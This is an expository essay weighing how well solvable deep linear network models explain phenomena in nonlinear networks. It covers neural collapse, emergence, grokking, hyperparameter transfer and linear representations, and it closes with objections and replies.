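Lampinen and Ganguli hoped that their theory would help people choose auxiliary tasks. This would require estimates of each task's signal-to-noise ratio and of the overlap between the tasks' features. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) proposes a proxy for the overlap in nonlinear networks, based on how well a network trained on one task performs on another without further training. But such a measure may not identify which tasks to train together. *Robust multi-task boosting using clustering and local ensembling* (2026) notes that how well features transfer from one task to another does not necessarily predict whether the two should be learned together, which also depends on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the optimiser.

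The formula for the size of the benefit is therefore the least tested part of the theory. The studies above compare tasks of varying similarity, mostly in small networks or on small images. None of them estimates the strengths and overlaps of real tasks, uses these to predict the benefit of joint training, and checks the prediction in a large model.

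## The case for and against linear theory as a guide

Whether formulas like Lampinen and Ganguli's are worth testing on large networks depends on how much activation functions matter during training. Nam and colleagues, who want theorists to solve linear models first, think activation functions matter less than most researchers assume.

### From shared layers to shared causes

Nam and colleagues call the way layers scale each other's learning the dynamical feedback principle. They argue that this feedback also operates in nonlinear networks, because the layers still multiply. When a linear model shows a phenomenon, they therefore attribute it to the layers.

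One can check the first step on a single hidden unit with activation function σ. Its output is bσ(ax), and e is the target minus the output. For one training example, gradient flow gives

τ da/dt = e b σ′(ax) x,  τ db/dt = e σ(ax).

Each weight still affects the growth of the other, but only through σ. When a ReLU unit is off, σ and its slope σ′ are both zero, so neither weight changes. With tanh, the feedback weakens as a grows. At x = 1, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises σ from 0.76 to 0.96, so b grows 27% faster, whereas in a linear network it would grow twice as fast. The slope falls from 0.42 to 0.07, so a grows about a sixth as fast as before.

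The second step, inferring that the same mechanism operates in nonlinear networks, is weaker. Linear networks show that multiplication between layers can produce plateaus in the training loss, but plateaus in a nonlinear network may have other causes. In linear self-attention, for example, they can come from random differences between the heads' starting weights. Similarly, the kernel account offers another explanation of why networks fit structured data sooner than random data.

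Differences between linear and nonlinear networks support safer conclusions than similarities do. If a linear network cannot reproduce something that a nonlinear network does under the same conditions, such as learning parity, the activation function must contribute to it. A linear network is therefore a useful control whether or not it resembles the network of interest.

### Neural collapse and emergence

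The evidence that a linear mechanism operates in nonlinear networks varies in strength. The weakest evidence is a resemblance between two curves or patterns. A successful numerical prediction is stronger, especially if researchers fix the theory's constants beforehand. An intervention is stronger still, because researchers change the quantity that the theory identifies and see whether the phenomenon changes as predicted. Even the result of an intervention may fit several theories.

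Neural collapse belongs in the weakest group. Late in the training of a classifier, the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activity for all training images of a class, and the class averages lie at equal distances from one another. To derive this from a linear model, theorists treat the hidden features of each image as freely adjustable numbers. The network is then a product of two matrices, the features and the last layer's weights, that must equal the matrix of targets Y. If the layers start small and stay balanced, the features H satisfy

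HᵀH = (YᵀY)^(1/2).

Suppose each class has 100 images, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The features of two images from the same class then each have a squared length of 0.1, and their inner product is also 0.1, so they are identical. Features of different classes are perpendicular. Subtracting the overall average puts the class features at the corners of a regular simplex, the pattern Papyan and co-workers had observed in trained networks.

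Simon and colleagues describe another explanation, which Zhu and co-workers published in 2021. With cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, and a little weight decay, collapse minimises the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty. This explanation depends on where training ends, while the linear one depends on small, balanced initial weights. Observing collapse isn't enough to distinguish them, but one could train networks from large, unbalanced weights, with and without weight decay, and see which ones collapse.

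Nam and colleagues' explanation of emergence, a sudden gain in ability during training or as models grow, has quantitative support. They model a network that learns many parity tasks, or skills, which appear in the data at different frequencies. The model gives each skill two weights, and the skill's strength follows the same sigmoid curve as a mode of a linear network, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. A skill that appears half as often should therefore take twice as long to emerge. After calibration on the first skill, the predicted curves matched those of a two-layer ReLU network as training time, data and the number of weights varied.

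However, the model is given a function that computes each parity, which no linear map of the inputs can do, whereas the ReLU network has to find these functions itself. If the skills are all equally hard to find, calibrating on one may account for the difficulty of finding the others. The match therefore supports the linear account of the order in which the network learns the skills but doesn't explain how it discovers them.

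### Interventions

Orthogonal initialisation came directly from linear theory. It made learning time independent of depth in the linear networks of Saxe and co-workers. Their 2013 paper also reported that it preserves gradients in deep nonlinear networks if they operate near the boundary between damping and amplifying their signals. How well it carries over depends on the activation function. A tanh layer with small signals behaves almost like a linear one, but a ReLU layer sets about half of its signals to zero, so it cannot preserve every direction even with orthogonal weights.

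Hyperparameter transfer has had more practical success, but it owes less to linear theory. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. With the usual scaling of weights, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as the network gets wider. It hardly changes with maximal update parameterisation (μP), the general form of mean-field parameterisation, so practitioners can tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. Greg Yang and co-workers derived μP by analysing nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width.

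Bordelon and Pehlevan later reproduced the effect in deep linear networks, along with its failure under neural tangent parameterisation. In residual networks, they found that the best learning rate changes by several orders of magnitude as depth grows if each layer's contribution has a fixed size, but stays nearly constant if each contribution is divided by the square root of the depth. These results show that transfer doesn't require activation functions. They explain a success others had already achieved, and Bordelon and Pehlevan leave the effect of nonlinearity to future work.

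The control of grokking is the best case for Nam and colleagues. They explain grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime. Their simplest model is a linear network with one input, one output and many hidden units, which has to learn a slope S. Let Σ₀ be the sum of (a² + b²)/2 over the hidden units at the start, and suppose that the network initially outputs zero. By the end of training, gradient flow has multiplied a + b in every unit by √u, where

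u = S/Σ₀ + √(1 + (S/Σ₀)²).

This factor is 1.005 when Σ₀ is 100 times S, where the network is lazy, and 14 when Σ₀ is a hundredth of S, where the network is rich. Making the starting weights or the network's output smaller, or the targets larger, should therefore remove the delay.

Kumar and co-workers confirmed this in 2024 by scaling down the outputs of a two-layer network trained on MNIST and a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Both then generalised without the delay. Kunin and co-workers shortened the delay in a transformer by giving its later layers larger starting weights, which makes the earlier layers do more of the learning.

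The MNIST result is weaker than it looks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets. On other data, researchers have produced it by greatly inflating the starting weights, so scaling the weights back down undoes the manipulation that caused the delay. The modular addition result is stronger because the delay occurs without such inflation. But a linear network cannot learn modular addition, so the linear theory can explain when the transformer's features start to change but not which features the transformer learns.

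### Solving the linear case and then testing nonlinear networks

Some recent studies solve a linear model and then test each conclusion in nonlinear networks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how concepts become directions in a network's hidden activity. Suppose a network's inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average activity for red circles from its average activity for red squares gives one direction, and doing the same for blue shapes gives another. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how abstract the concept of shape is, and it is 1 if they are the same. In that case, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on hidden activity, generalises better to blue shapes after training only on red ones.

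The cosine equals (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Here ν compares the strength of two patterns, dividing the one that depends on the combination of shape and colour by the one that depends on shape alone. If ν has the values ν_x in the inputs and ν_y in the targets, a balanced linear network with L hidden layers ends training with

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) ν_y^(L/(L+1))

in its last hidden layer. With ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.08, the inputs have a cosine of 0.33. One hidden layer raises it to 0.67 and four raise it to 0.79, with a limit of 0.85. The theory also predicts that smaller starting weights give a higher peak during training. Small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes showed both effects, averaged over 20 runs.

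In very wide two-layer networks, Yang and colleagues found that the error function, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh, gives nearly the linear result, but ReLU does not. If ν_y = 0, the linear theory gives a final cosine of 1 whatever the inputs. A ReLU network reaches 1 only if ν_x is at most 1. At ν_x = 6.5, their formula for ReLU gives −0.33, so the shape directions for red and blue objects partly oppose each other.

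Yang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, neither activation function can make a concept more abstract, and both usually make it less abstract. They therefore replaced the activation function in one block of a trained transformer with the identity, just before the point where they measured hidden activity. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, this raised the abstraction score for all 18 concepts tested. Each concept was a translation between two languages, represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18 concepts, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average.

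This is an intervention in a modern language model, although the gain is small. The prediction came from the nonlinear extension, because a linear network has no activation function to remove. The linear solution supplied the quantities to track and a baseline for judging what each activation function changes.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much a network's function reveals about its hidden activity. In a linear network, multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse does not change the output. With one weight per layer, a = b = √2 and a = 4, b = 0.5 both multiply the input by 2, but they produce different hidden activity.

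Input noise affects both pairs equally because its effect depends only on the product ab. Small independent noise in the weights raises the expected squared error in proportion to a² + b², which is 4 for the first pair and 16.25 for the second. Robustness to weight noise therefore requires small weights and activity, which ties the similarities between a network's hidden representations to the task, but a network can perform well on new data without meeting this constraint.

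Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST from eight random starts. They then altered the hidden layers in ways that left the output unchanged, for example by adding copies of units or units with no outgoing weights. The altered networks had the same test error without noise but generally lost accuracy faster when the weights were noisy. Networks with copied units lost less accuracy because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The researchers also arranged the hidden activity for 1,024 images to look like a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions while working differently inside, so matching training curves are limited evidence of a shared mechanism.

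### The broader defence of solvable models

Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems from which physicists learned what to look for in complicated ones. They add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to include the linear case, so solutions to the linear case might serve as a starting point.

Their best example is the balance law. Later work traced this law, first seen as a curiosity of linear networks, to a symmetry, much as conservation of energy follows from the fact that physical laws do not change over time. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each continuous way of changing the weights that leaves the output unchanged. A linear network's output is unchanged by any invertible mixing of its hidden units, so gradient flow conserves a whole matrix. A ReLU network allows only the rescaling of individual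 units, for example doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, so gradient flow conserves one number per unit. Attention and normalisation layers also have conserved quantities, which change in predictable ways under SGD. The linear result therefore led to a general principle, which also predicts how much of the balance law still holds with an activation function.

Simon and colleagues describe the link between learning strong modes first and good generalisation as a hypothesis. They do not claim that linear models are enough, and they list solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning as an open problem.

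### Objections and replies

**Activation functions may be essential.** Nam and colleagues accept that practical networks need activation functions and that some phenomena may depend on them. But they argue that researchers first attributed grokking to the complexity of algorithmic data, until the lazy-to-rich account showed otherwise. This is a reason to try the linear model early, but one success does not show how often it will work.

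In trained language models, some layers rely on their activation functions much more than others. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fitted the best linear map to each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that contains the activation function. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the fitted map explained 99.6% of the variance in one block's output but only 22% in another's.

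*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced these blocks with fixed matrices in the larger GPT-2 Medium, with 50 steps of further training after each replacement. The model predicted text as well as the original with five of its middle blocks replaced, and better with only two replaced, though the extra training may account for some of that. Each further replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 5 percentage points. But these models learned with their activation functions in place, so the experiments show that some blocks hardly need nonlinearity after training, not that the model could have learned without it.

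Nam and colleagues also suggest treating nonlinearity as a small correction to a solved linear model. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) begins to do this by gradually changing the activation function from the identity to a smooth nonlinear function. It calculates where the error surface changes qualitatively, and its predictions agreed with explicit calculations for networks 3 to 100 units wide. The approach suits activations such as the error function, whose result for abstraction approaches the linear one smoothly. It is less promising for parity, where the linear model learns nothing that a correction could improve.

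**Theorists may select successes after the fact.** *Quick paper review*, a critical Alignment Forum post about Simon and colleagues' paper, argues that this kind of theory has mostly explained phenomena that researchers already knew. It makes an exception for methods such as μP, but says that experiments or simple toy models could also produce them. It also reports that deep learning engineers have not found the academic theories useful for language models. The criticism applies to neural collapse and to Bordelon and Pehlevan's account of hyperparameter transfer, but not to orthogonal initialisation.

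Simon and colleagues anticipate the complaint that theory is far from explaining language models. They reply that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, and cite scaling rules and theoretically motivated optimisers as examples. This reply answers the objection that theory is useless better than the objection that it explains results only after they are known.

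**Rival theories explain the same curves.** Jeffares and van der Schaar list several accounts of grokking, including the lazy-to-rich transition, changes in a network's effective number of parameters, sudden jumps in the size of its weights and the gradual learning of better representations. Researchers have also induced grokking by hiding information in the way they encode the data. Some of these accounts may describe the same process in different terms, so the success of one does not refute the others.

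Jeffares and van der Schaar see little value in explaining such rare phenomena one at a time, but think the phenomena are useful for testing broad theories. Nam and colleagues partly meet this standard by applying one principle to four phenomena. Jeffares and van der Schaar also want researchers to try to falsify competing theories and to register predictions before running experiments. Linear theory suits this well because its formulas give numerical predictions. The untested formula for the transfer benefit would be a good place to start.
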